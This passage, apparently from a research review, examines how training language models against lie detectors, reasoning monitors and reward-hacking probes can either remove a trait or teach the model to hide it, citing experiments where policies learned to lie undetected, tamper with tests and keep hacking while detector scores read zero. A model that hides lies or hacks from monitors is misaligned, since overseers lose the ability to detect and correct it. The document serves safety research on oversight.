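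Results from larger models are more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and used them to track two frontier reinforcement learning runs at the company. Monitorability rose in the early steps and did not fall materially afterwards. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. But two runs are little evidence about training in general, and OpenAI lists several ways monitorability could still decline. Limits on the length of reasoning encourage a model to write less, a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low reward, and random noise in training may cause drift.

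The results also varied by trait. Monitorability was very low in Scruples, an environment that tests whether reasoning reveals sycophancy. Even before applying any penalty, an experimenter would have less reason to trust the chain of thought when studying sycophancy than when studying reward hacking.

Suppose an unpenalised policy hacks in 80% of tasks throughout training, but the share of those hacks visible in its reasoning falls from 90% to 45%. An experimenter who estimates the hacking rate from the reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had fallen from 72% to 36%. If a penalised policy also appeared to hack in 36% of tasks, the experimenter might conclude that the penalty had made no difference, when the penalised policy's true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 80%. Both runs therefore need labels that don't depend on the model's chain of thought.

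### The dispute over grading reasoning

Developers disagree about whether any part of the reward should depend on the reasoning. OpenAI says it should not. In its account, a reasoning model learns during training that its chain of thought is private and that it is not punished for what it writes there. Training selects for reasoning that helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the text should contain the thinking the model actually uses. Penalising the reasoning would give the model a reason to write something else.

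OpenAI has not always managed to follow this policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that automated graders had access to the chains of thought of some recent models during training. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on reasoning would reduce monitorability, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning.

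In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with accidental access to the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of the training samples. OpenAI had shown that this access had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed roughly constant. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that no serious damage occurred, and estimates that it removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

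The remaining concern is rare traits. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the graded samples and the grader lowers the reward only in those samples. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so a general monitorability score would stay the same. The test of the grader might also miss the effect, because graders with slightly different prompts may disagree in perhaps 3% of cases anyway, which would mask a 1% effect from access to the reasoning. Redwood Research gives about a 3% chance that training suppressed reports of this kind. Even a weak, accidental penalty can therefore hide a rare trait before the intended experiment begins.

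Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Claude Mythos was being trained. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error affected far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6. If an experimenter starts a penalised run from a released model, earlier training may therefore have already shaped the model's reasoning, and an unpenalised run from the same model would not reveal this.

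Leaving a model's reasoning alone doesn't keep it informative. If task reward or output penalties can make it less informative, a developer may need to shape it with a reward that has the opposite effect. Anwar and colleagues tested a reward that favours reasoning connected to the model's own answer. For each response, they calculate the answer's probability given its own chain of thought and divide it by the answer's average probability across the 16 chains of thought sampled for the same prompt. The response earns a bonus based on the logarithm of this ratio. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 with its own reasoning and 0.1 on average, the ratio is 8. If the answer is equally likely with all 16 chains of thought, the ratio is 1 and the bonus is zero.

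This method needs no labels for the trait. Anwar and colleagues compared it with a label-based reward, which gives the model +1 when a fixed monitor reaches the right conclusion from the model's reasoning and −1 otherwise. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult maths problems with a flaw in the scoring. When they rewarded the model both for the task and for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning, it learned to exploit the flaw without alerting the monitor. When they added the information bonus, the model exploited the flaw less and its reasoning was more transparent. Across their environments, the bonus prevented obfuscation even when they trained against a monitor, and it kept the reasoning as monitorable as the label-based reward did.

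These results suggest that rewarding reasoning doesn't have to make it less informative, but they don't yet show that the method is safe for frontier models. The bonus makes the reasoning more informative about the output in general, but not necessarily about the trait a developer cares about. The argument that the bonus can't reduce monitorability for any trait depends on the assumption that training only adds relevant information to the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed. They could also check what the monitor missed because their experiments used known flaws, but a developer looking for an unknown trait couldn't do this.

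Some arguments for shaping a model's reasoning are unrelated to monitoring. If the model reasons and answers in the same character, training may directly reinforce good motives rather than an ability to predict what a good assistant would say. That might make the character more robust, but it would also push the reasoning towards text that looks acceptable, which OpenAI wants to avoid.

Redwood Research welcomes efforts to prevent accidental grading, but warns against focusing too much on it. Later models sometimes train on earlier models' outputs and may inherit their reasoning habits. Training on outputs alone can also change a model's reasoning. Either effect could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

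The simplest way to measure a reward cost is to leave the reasoning ungraded in both the penalised and unpenalised runs and label the trait from behaviour. An experimenter who adds an information bonus should add it to both runs and compare them on the original reward alone. Otherwise the measured cost would include any reward the model loses by making its reasoning more informative.

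## When training against a detector removes the trait and when it hides it

A penalised run measures the smaller of two losses, the reward lost by dropping the trait and the reward lost by hiding it. Its result therefore depends on what lets a model hide the trait while losing little reward. Cundy and Gleave studied this for lying by training language models with lie detectors of varying accuracy. They then used separate labels to see which models had become honest and which had learned to lie undetected.

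### The lie-detector experiment

The experiment imitates a developer who can't afford expert review of every answer. Ordinary raters prefer lies they don't notice, while experts recognise lies and prefer the truth. The developer trains a probe on a few expert-labelled answers and runs it on the rest. Experts then review the answers the probe flags, and ordinary raters judge the others.

Cundy and Gleave replaced the raters with a formula. Each prompt in their 65,000-example dataset has one truthful and one deceptive answer. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and scored the remaining answers as described earlier, with 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. For each pair, they drew the rater's choice at random, with

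probability of preferring the truth = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

With these scores, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it about 12% of the time. The probe influences training only through these choices. The researchers could vary the probe's true positive rate by moving its threshold and leave everything else the same.

Most of the runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it briefly on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model for KL regularisation. They then continued training with one of two algorithms.

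GRPO needs a score for every new answer, so the researchers first trained a reward model on the raters' choices and had it score the policy's answers in groups of eight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the fixed pairs, without a reward model or new answers. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as the baseline. GRPO can therefore reward a new kind of lie as soon as the policy produces it, whereas DPO learns only from the lies in the dataset.

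### Honest and evasive policies

Under GRPO, policies lied in more than 85% of their answers once the probe's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. With more accurate probes they were mostly honest. The switch is abrupt, but the threshold is uncertain, since an appendix reports one nearer 60% for the same reward model. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic true positive rates, and their lying increased only gradually as the probe got worse.

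We can convert these results into measured reward costs. Suppose the original reward is 2 for any lie and 1 for the truth, and a flagged lie incurs a penalty of 3. The best lying policy earns 2 and the best honest policy earns 1, so the true reward cost of lying is 1. The table uses three policies that the researchers examined in detail, and assumes that an unpenalised policy would lie every time.

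| Algorithm | True positive rate | Answers that are lies | Original reward | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | 1.15 | 0.85 |

An experimenter who looked only at the reward when training with the weaker probe would conclude that the policy can stop lying with almost no loss of reward. Training with the stronger probe gives a measured loss close to the true one.

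The DPO result looks better than it is. The original chat model already lied in about 22% of its answers, so a DPO policy that lies in just under 25% of them hasn't lost the trait. An unpenalised DPO policy might also not learn to lie in every answer. If it lied in 73% of its answers, the rate at which raters preferred undetected lies, it would earn 1.73 and the measured cost would be only 0.58.

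### Why the switch comes far above one third

If a policy lies without regard to the probe, a probe with true positive rate *t* flags a share *t* of its lies. The average reward for a lie is then

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This exceeds the 1 point for telling the truth only if *t* is below the earlier threshold of 1/3. At *t* = 0.7, such a policy would earn −0.1 points per lie, but policies trained at about that rate lied most of the time.

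The calculation fails because a policy can learn which lies the probe misses. The average reward for a lie depends on the share of the policy's own lies that the probe flags after training. If the policy lowers that share from 70% to 10%, a lie earns 1.7 on average.

The policy needs some undetected lies to learn from. The next table estimates how often they would occur early in training. It assumes that the model initially lies in 22% of its answers, that the probe catches these lies as often as it catches those in the dataset, and that the eight answers to a prompt are independent.

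| True positive rate | Average reward for an indiscriminate lie | Answers that are undetected lies | Groups of eight with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.10 | 15.4% | 74% |
| 70% | −0.10 | 6.6% | 42% |
| 90% | −0.70 | 2.2% | 16% |
| 99% | −0.97 | 0.2% | 2% |

At a true positive rate of 70%, lying earns less than telling the truth on average, but in 42% of groups of eight answers, at least one is a lie that earns 2 points. If the other seven are truthful, GRPO makes the lie more likely and the truthful answers less likely. Flagged lies become rarer at the same time, so the probe misses a growing share of the lies that remain.

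Training behaves differently when the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader that wrongly accepts some bad answers and wrongly rejects some good ones, regardless of their content. In their model, training moves towards whichever kind of answer the grader accepts more often, so errors too small to favour bad answers only slow learning. Their experiments on Python problems showed the same boundary, where good and bad answers earn the same reward on average. For the lie detector, the corresponding point is one third, so a switch at 70% suggests that the policies were exploiting a pattern in the probe's misses.

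*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training tolerated injected noise. The best unit-test reward during a run was 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.851 when both were 40%, though each figure comes from a single seed.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found the same contrast. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a policy could learn to trigger sometimes ruined a training run even when they were rare at first. In one controlled study from the review, the harm depended on how often the starting model triggered the error and how much reward it gained by doing so. One such error cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, which was rewarded only half the time, did no such harm because the policy never learned to exploit it.

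Having experts check answers chosen at random could therefore make hiding harder without a better probe. With 120,000 answers and a true positive rate of 80%, Cundy and Gleave calculate that their method would use 54,600 expert labels. Spread at random, those labels would cover 45.5% of the answers. A lie would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.455, or about 0.64, on average, which is less than a truthful answer would earn. A policy couldn't reduce its chance of being checked by choosing its lies carefully, but it could still benefit from lies that experts miss.

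### What the reward model learns about the probe

Even at a true positive rate of 99%, the 150,000 answers in a GRPO run would include about 330 undetected lies if the model kept lying at its starting rate. If each of these earned 2 points, the policy might eventually learn to hide its lies at any true positive rate below 100%. But the policy receives only the reward model's estimates of the scores, and the reward model has to learn from the raters' choices which lies go undetected.

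If the reward model couldn't distinguish the lies that pass from those that don't, it would score all lies by their average success. A lie wins 0.73(1 − *t*) + 0.12*t* of its comparisons with the truth, which is more than half only if *t* is below about 0.38. A switch at 70% therefore implies that the reward model had learned something about the probe's mistakes, and that the policy learned to exploit them through it.

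A more accurate probe misses fewer lies, so the reward model has fewer of them to learn from. Among roughly 60,000 pairs, the probe misses about 18,000 lies at a true positive rate of 70%, 3,000 at 95% and 600 at 99%. The preference labels for these pairs are also noisy, because raters prefer the truth in 27% of them.

Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by training a second reward model directly on the scores of 2, 1 and −1. They expected it to produce more lying because it had better information about which lies get past the detector. Policies trained with it became honest only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model, so improving the reward model made lies easier to hide.

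The researchers doubted that this was the whole explanation. As the probe's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model scored correctly rose only from 35% to 55%, yet the policies' lying rate rose from about 25% to 90%. But a worse probe also leaves more lies undetected. If the model starts by lying in 22% of its answers, undetected, correctly scored lies make up about 0.9% of all answers at the 88% true positive rate (22% × 12% × 35%) and 3.6% at the 70% rate (22% × 30% × 55%). The policy therefore has about four times as many opportunities to learn from such lies, and GRPO can amplify that difference over a long training run.

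### How each factor changes the price of hiding

The KL charge puts a price on both hiding and honesty, because either can move the policy away from the reference model. As in the earlier formula for the best policy under this charge, the most common kind of answer depends on how often the reference model gives it and how much reward it earns. Let *m* be the reward model's margin in favour of an undetected lie over the truth, and β the weight on the KL charge. At the optimum, undetected lies outnumber truthful answers if

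*m* > β × ln(share of truthful answers ÷ share of undetected lies)

where both shares are those of the reference model. Using the starting model's 78% and 6.6% as stand-ins, and the experiment's default β of 0.1, the margin must exceed 0.25 at a true positive rate of 70%. It must exceed 0.36 at 90% and 0.59 at 99%. The true margin is 1, so accurate scores would favour hiding in all three cases. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards and a finite run may stop well short of the optimum, but it shows how the factors work together.

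A more accurate probe makes hiding lies harder but leaves honesty about as hard as before. It raises the required margin, because hidden lies are rarer in the reference model's answers. It also lowers the margin the reward model learns, because fewer examples show that such lies are rewarded.

Regularisation matters most when the probe is mediocre. When the probe's true positive rate was about 68% and β was below 0.05, around 90% of the GRPO policies' answers were undetected lies. The lying rate fell towards zero as β rose. At very low β, the answers also became repetitive and less fluent. At a true positive rate of about 91%, changing β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to score them highly. If *m* is near zero or negative, training puts little pressure on a policy to hide its lies, even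 when the penalty for doing so is small.

DPO makes hiding harder by limiting exploration. The policy doesn't sample its own lies during training, so it has to learn what lets a lie pass the detector from a single pair of answers per prompt. With a probe at about 90%, DPO policies lied in fewer than 10% of their answers however small β was. That is well below the starting model's rate, so they had lost at least part of the trait.

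Staying close to a reference model helps only if that model is honest. If the reference model shows a trait in a share *p* of its answers, a policy that drops the trait completely must have a KL divergence from it of at least −ln(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for a reference model that lies in 22% of its answers and 1.6 for one that lies in 80%. Strong regularisation towards a dishonest model therefore penalises honesty heavily. An experimenter who starts from a model that already has the trait can't expect the protection that Cundy and Gleave found with a mostly honest one.

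### Larger models and other tasks

The original GRPO policies had at most eight billion parameters and all learned from one dataset, in which training and test prompts came from the same source. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same dataset with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training to keep the policy's KL divergence from the reference model near a fixed target.

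Hollinsworth and colleagues confirmed that accurate probes lead to mostly honest policies, but lying rose less steeply as the probe got worse. With a true positive rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. So training against a probe that caught almost every lie in the dataset still did not remove lying completely. They think the curve is flatter mostly because they controlled KL divergence differently and trained the reward model for less time.

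When the probe's true positive rate was 80% or less, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, perhaps because they learned the probe's mistakes more easily. The policies still became more honest as model size increased, apparently because the larger reference models lied less to begin with. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of the reward model's preference from that of the reference model's lying. Both factors seem to matter, but some sets contain few runs, and the researchers did not vary either factor independently.

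The true positive rates in both studies probably overstate how well a probe would work on lies that a model tells unprompted. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models to deceive, their probe separated the lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies from an eight-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these unprompted lies were subtle, and some disclosed nearly as much as the truthful answers did, so the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken. Still, a threshold that catches 90% of the lies in a test set may catch far fewer of the lies that training reinforces. *Did you lie?* (2026) similarly found that detectors can do much worse on lying that a model has learned in training than on lying that a prompt requests. It did not train any model against a detector, and doing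 so could lower the detection rates further.

The labels are also uncertain. For one policy trained with a true positive rate of about 70%, the lying rate was 57.5% under the original judge's instructions and 74% under a broader definition of deception. A human reviewer agreed with the broader definition in 28 of the 33 cases where the two differed. The gap was only 6.5 percentage points for the model before training, so an experimenter using the narrower definition would overestimate how much of the trait training had removed. The error would be largest for a policy under pressure to hide the trait.

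False positives may matter less than expected. In a cheaper version of the method, every flagged answer scores −1, whether or not it is a lie. Cundy and Gleave saw more lying in this version at a true positive rate of about 95%, mostly because of one policy, and suggested that false positives might reveal information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect, even with a probe that wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers. Neither study measured task success, so neither could show whether false positives make a policy worse at solving problems, which an experimenter needs to know to measure a reward cost.

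Tests with other traits show that an exploitable detector doesn't always lead to hiding. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to filter training samples in which a model kept reasoning for show after it had settled on an answer. This reasoning became less common, and the original probe still separated it perfectly from genuine reasoning, according to labels obtained by making the model answer early. Dropping the extra text probably loses little reward when the model has already settled on its answer, so removing the trait is easier than hiding it. In the coding task, however, tampering brought most of the reward, and most policies that Wong and colleagues penalised with a probe ended up tampering.

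*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding tests that accept some faulty programs by accident. In each of three model families, training did not increase the share of accepted programs that were faulty, even in a run twice as long. Close to half of the reward from these gaps in the tests still went to programs with real bugs. A policy can keep benefiting from a detector's mistakes without learning to cause more of them, so an experimenter who sees no increase can't conclude that the reward is unaffected by those mistakes.

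### How strong regularisation biases the measured cost

Anything that discourages a policy from finding hidden forms of a trait can also discourage it from finding honest ways to earn the reward. The lie-detector experiments avoid this problem because a truthful answer is always available and always earns 1 point. In a coding task, a policy that stops tampering has to get better at programming to recover the reward, which may move it far from the reference model.

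Suppose that on a certain problem the reference model writes a correct program 1% of the time, tampers successfully 10% of the time and fails 89% of the time. With enough training, it could learn to solve the problem every time, so giving up tampering has no true reward cost. If the KL divergence from the reference model on whole answers is limited to 0.15, an unpenalised policy can pass the tests in at most about 31% of attempts, mostly by tampering. Giving up tampering uses most of that allowance, so a policy that does so can solve the problem in only about 5% of attempts. If each pass earns one point, the measured cost is 0.26, although the true cost is zero.

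The bias can also go the other way. Strong regularisation could keep an unpenalised policy from adopting a trait that is very rare before training, as test tampering was in Qwen3-4B. The penalised and unpenalised runs would then earn about the same reward, and giving up tampering would appear to lose no reward, even if tampering would have greatly increased reward in a longer or less restricted run. DPO can cause a similar problem by holding back the unpenalised policy.

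Repeating both runs at several strengths of regularisation helps to separate these effects, provided the experimenter also has ground-truth labels for the trait. If the measured reward cost falls as regularisation weakens and the penalised policy stays free of the trait, stronger regularisation had probably restricted the policy's search for solutions without the trait. If the reward cost falls because the trait has returned undetected, the weaker runs measure how much reward the policy loses by hiding the trait rather than removing it. The labels are necessary because the reward can look the same in both cases.

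## Checking whether the trait is gone

Penalised training lowers the detector's score whether the policy drops the trait or hides it, so a low final score is weak evidence that the trait is gone, even if the detector was accurate before training. To tell which happened, experimenters need evidence from a source that was not optimised during training.

### The same score with 9% and 94% hacking

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems. The model saw one test for each problem and was rewarded for passing it, so a program that worked only for that test earned as much reward as a real solution. A response counted as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one of the problem's two hidden tests, which were not used in training. In the one run without a penalty, 98% of the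 final responses were hacks.

Zhou and Tao penalised the model with three detectors, using three seeds for each. All three had passed a check on 256 stored responses, half of them hacks. The check measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen innocent response. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and these detectors reached 0.73–0.78. A language-model judge reached only 0.505, so they did not train against it.

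Two of the detectors measure how early the model commits to an answer. They cut its reasoning short, have it answer from the part that remains, and count how often that answer matches its final one. One detector combines results from five cuts, and the other uses a single cut a quarter of the way through. Writing a program for one known test takes little reasoning, so early commitment tends to accompany hacking in this task.

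The table shows the six runs penalised for early commitment. The measured cost is the difference in reward between each run and the unpenalised run, which passed the visible test on 98.4% of problems. The calculation counts each pass as one point and leaves out a small deduction for long programs.

| Detector | Seed | Median score | Hacks | Visible test passed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
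| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 57.8% | 0.41 |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 94.5% | 0.04 |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 91.4% | 0.07 |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 0.05 |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 43.8% | 0.55 |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 43.8% | 0.55 |

The median score was zero in every run, although the hacking rate ranged from 9% to 94%. The average scores were no more reliable. With the single cut, the run that hacked most had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two. An experimenter who took a zero score as proof that hacking was gone would conclude from three of these runs that hacking is worth 4–7 points out of 100, and from the other three that it is worth 41–55.

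Three seeds per detector are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. The three runs with less hacking might have changed with more training, since one of the others turned to hacking only at step 96 of 120. A zero was also easy to reach, because the penalty applied only to responses that scored above the average for their prompt. Zhou and Tao acknowledge this, but point out that it doesn't explain why such different policies have the same score.

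The third detector, a probe, failed because it was read at a different position during training than in the check on stored responses. In the check, Zhou and Tao read it at the end of the program. During training, the software first added a fixed question about truthfulness and a fixed reply, and read the probe after those. Its score there was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so the penalty was effectively zero throughout. All three policies ended with 95–97% hacks. Because nothing had discouraged hacking, the measured cost was only 0.01–0.02, which a naive reading would take to mean that the model can do without hacking.

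An experimenter can catch this fault before training by running stored hacks through the training code itself and checking that they score high. If the score is already at its minimum at step one, nothing the policy has learned can have caused it.

### Ground-truth outcomes withheld from training

Only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups of runs reliably. Outcomes that training never used are the strongest check available, because a policy can't change them by disguising the trait. The experimenter also has to avoid using them to make choices about training. If someone tries ten penalty sizes and keeps the run with the fewest hacks on the hidden tests, they have used those tests to select the policy, and the final figure should come from a fresh set.

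Outcome labels can be wrong in both directions. With only two hidden tests per problem, a program can pass both without solving the general problem. A genuine attempt with a bug can pass the visible test but fail a hidden one, and so be labelled a hack. In one of the runs with a high hacking rate, 86 of the 113 responses labelled as hacks did not fit the usual pattern, and Zhou and Tao left them unexplained. They also read 90 failed programs from the three runs with less hacking and judged 88 to be genuine attempts at a general solution. The low reward in those runs therefore came mostly from genuine attempts that failed, rather than from a policy that no longer produced genuine attempts.

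An evaluation that finds no hacks only puts an upper bound on the hack rate, and that bound depends on the number of responses. Zhou and Tao evaluated 128 responses per policy. If none had been hacks, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 responses with no hacks.

A policy may also lose the trait on the training tasks but keep it elsewhere. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a fixed penalty for detected hacks, then measured hacking on two sets of programming problems outside the training task. As the penalty rose, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other, so the effect carried over only partly. Hacks on other problems don't distort a reward cost measured on the training task, because they earn no reward on it. But they matter to a developer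 who wants to know whether the model has lost the trait in general.

Many traits have no outcome test. For example, no program can run an answer to determine whether it flattered the user. An experimenter has to rely on weaker checks for these traits.

### A detector trained afresh on the finished policy

One check is to train a new detector on the finished policy's own responses after the penalised run ends. The policy has had no chance to adapt to this detector. Using the policy's own responses also matters because detectors trained on hacks that a prompt requested may miss the hacks that reinforcement learning produces, according to work that Zhou and Tao cite.

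Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why a new detector is needed, using small text classifiers rather than policies. One network turned each tweet into a list of numbers, called a representation. A second network used the representation to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and a third, the adversary, used it to predict the author's race. Training adjusted the first network to make the second more accurate and the adversary less accurate. The race labels came from an earlier dataset, where they were inferred from location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect.

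In this experiment, the adversary serves as the detector and task accuracy as the reward. The adversary kept learning throughout training, which should make hiding harder than with a fixed probe. Its accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which is chance because the tweets were balanced by race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its output, using the adversary's design and the same tweets.

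| Task | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Race recovered, no adversary | Race recovered, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |

The adversary had removed some of the information about race, but much less than its score suggested. For the sentiment task, the new classifier did even better on 166,000 tweets not used in the original training, recovering race 59.7% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score during training without checking it against a separately trained classifier.

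That score doesn't show that race was still recoverable in both tasks. Someone who trusted it would conclude that removing race lowers accuracy by 2.7 points in the sentiment task and not at all in the mention task, but those figures reflect only partial removal. In the sentiment task, the adversary eliminated 8.5 of the 14.5 points by which the classifier had beaten chance. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, removing the rest would bring the loss to about 4.6 points, or more if the remaining information is more closely tied to sentiment. In the mention task, the adversary eliminated 8.4 of 21.5 points. The 0.3-point gain in accuracy there is probably noise and doesn't indicate what removing the other 13.1 points would do.

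The 2.7 points are not a good estimate of the accuracy lost to partial removal either. When Elazar and Goldberg used three adversaries at once, the new classifier recovered race with 56.5% accuracy, almost the same as before, but sentiment accuracy was 66.5%, a loss of only 0.9 points. Most of the original loss therefore seems to have come from imperfect training. With five adversaries, their most thorough setting for this task, the classifier still recovered race with 54.8% accuracy.

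### What later work on concept removal has added

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to track the loss of accuracy all the way to full removal. They used tweets from the same source, with representations from BERT, a larger language model. The best of the earlier methods they tested left race recoverable at 9–13 points above chance. Their method removes information about race in small steps. After each step, they measure task accuracy and train several new classifiers to recover race, counting only the most successful. They continue until even that classifier is close to chance, which gives a cost curve like the one defined earlier for policies.

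How much accuracy fell after full removal depended on the removal method and on the model that produced the representations. When the method could use the task labels to decide what to preserve, it removed race with little loss of accuracy, but the loss was more noticeable without those labels. Removing gender from short professional biographies, with the task labels available, lowered accuracy mildly for representations from a DeepSeek model and more for those from BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest that such a loss may reflect what a particular model has learned rather than a real link between the attribute and the task. A measured reward cost likewise depends on the training method and the starting model, even when the trait is completely gone.

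If a new classifier does no better than chance, that shows only that classifiers of that kind can't recover the trait. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that methods proven to remove an attribute usually guarantee this only against linear classifiers. For the more powerful nonlinear methods, it is unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover. They prove a stronger guarantee for their method, which splits the original representation into the attribute and everything else. If the second part is statistically independent of the attribute, and the two parts together reproduce the original exactly, then no classifier can recover the attribute from the second part, and no other information has been lost. However, the proof assumes that the attribute was independent of all the other information to begin with, and real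 training is not guaranteed to meet the conditions.

A new detector can also score well when the trait is absent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes pick up features that merely correlate with the concept, even in a setup designed to make them learn only the concept. If a coding policy previously hacked mainly on hard problems, a new probe may have learned to recognise hard problems instead of hacking. Testing it on honest solutions to hard problems would reveal the mistake.

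In the tweet experiments, every tweet came with a race label that didn't depend on the network. Policies are also harder to check because a trait such as tampering exists only in the policy's responses, so someone has to find examples of it before a new detector can learn from them. In practice, reviewers label a few hundred responses carefully, then use the new detector to extend those labels to many thousands. If they find no examples, they can't train the detector, and the review itself becomes the evidence on whether the trait is gone.

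It takes less work to train a second detector in advance and keep it out of the penalty. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-8B was penalised using a detector based on word frequencies. On the policy's own responses, that detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so by the end it usually rated a hack as less suspicious than an honest solution. Hacks had climbed back to 46% of the responses that passed the visible tests, and a different detector, kept out of the penalty, flagged 96% of them. However, Zhou and Tao cite other experiments in which policies trained to evade some probes could also evade probes they had never faced, so the second detector should differ from the first as much as possible.

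### The detector on a frozen copy

If the penalty used a probe on the policy's own activations, a frozen copy of the original model can also help check after training whether the trait is gone. The experimenter runs the trained policy's responses through the copy and compares the probe's score on the copy with its score on the policy. If the score is high on the copy but low on the policy, this is evidence that the text still shows the trait and only the internal representation has changed. If both scores are low, the text itself has changed, either because the trait is gone or because the policy now expresses it in a form the probe misses, and the scores do little to distinguish these two cases.

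Zhou and Tao applied this check to all ten of their runs. They used the policy trained without a penalty as the frozen copy, because they had fitted the probe on that network. In one run, 88% of responses were hacks, but the probe's average score for the run's responses was 0.25 on the policy's own activations, compared with 0.61 on the frozen copy's. Training in that run had penalised early commitment and had not used the probe, so a network's representations can drift away from a probe even without pressure to do so.

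The check did not reliably separate runs with little hacking from runs with a lot. On the policies' own activations, the two groups' scores overlapped. On the frozen copy, the three runs with little hacking had the lowest averages, at 0.10–0.25, compared with 0.32–0.75 for the other seven. But the gap is narrow, and nobody had chosen a threshold before seeing the results. An experimenter who saw only the 0.32 could easily have taken that run for a success, although 95% of its responses were hacks. Part of the trouble is that the probe was mediocre from the start, with an AUC of 0.775, and using a frozen copy can't make it more accurate.

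### Lifting the penalty and timing the trait's return

If a penalty has only suppressed a trait, the trait should come back quickly once the penalty stops. The experimenter continues training on the original reward alone and counts the steps until the trait reappears.

The idea comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a language model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, discuss a model that had apparently lost its knowledge of hazardous biology. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training on five examples, none of them from the material it was meant to forget, its accuracy rose to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model that much, so most of the knowledge must still have been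 there.

However, Feng and colleagues also show that retraining can teach a model something new. They took a model released before anyone had written a set of questions about fictional authors, so it could not have known the answers. Training it on questions about some of the authors raised its accuracy on questions about the others, evidently because the questions shared patterns that helped it guess. In a test of unlearning, such a gain would look like the return of knowledge that had been hidden rather than removed.

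The ambiguity is worse for a trait that increases reward, because training on the original reward teaches any policy the trait. In the coding runs described earlier, the unpenalised model almost never tampered at first, but began to within 80–100 steps. The trait is therefore expected to return after the penalty ends even if it had completely gone, and only the speed of its return can help show whether it had.

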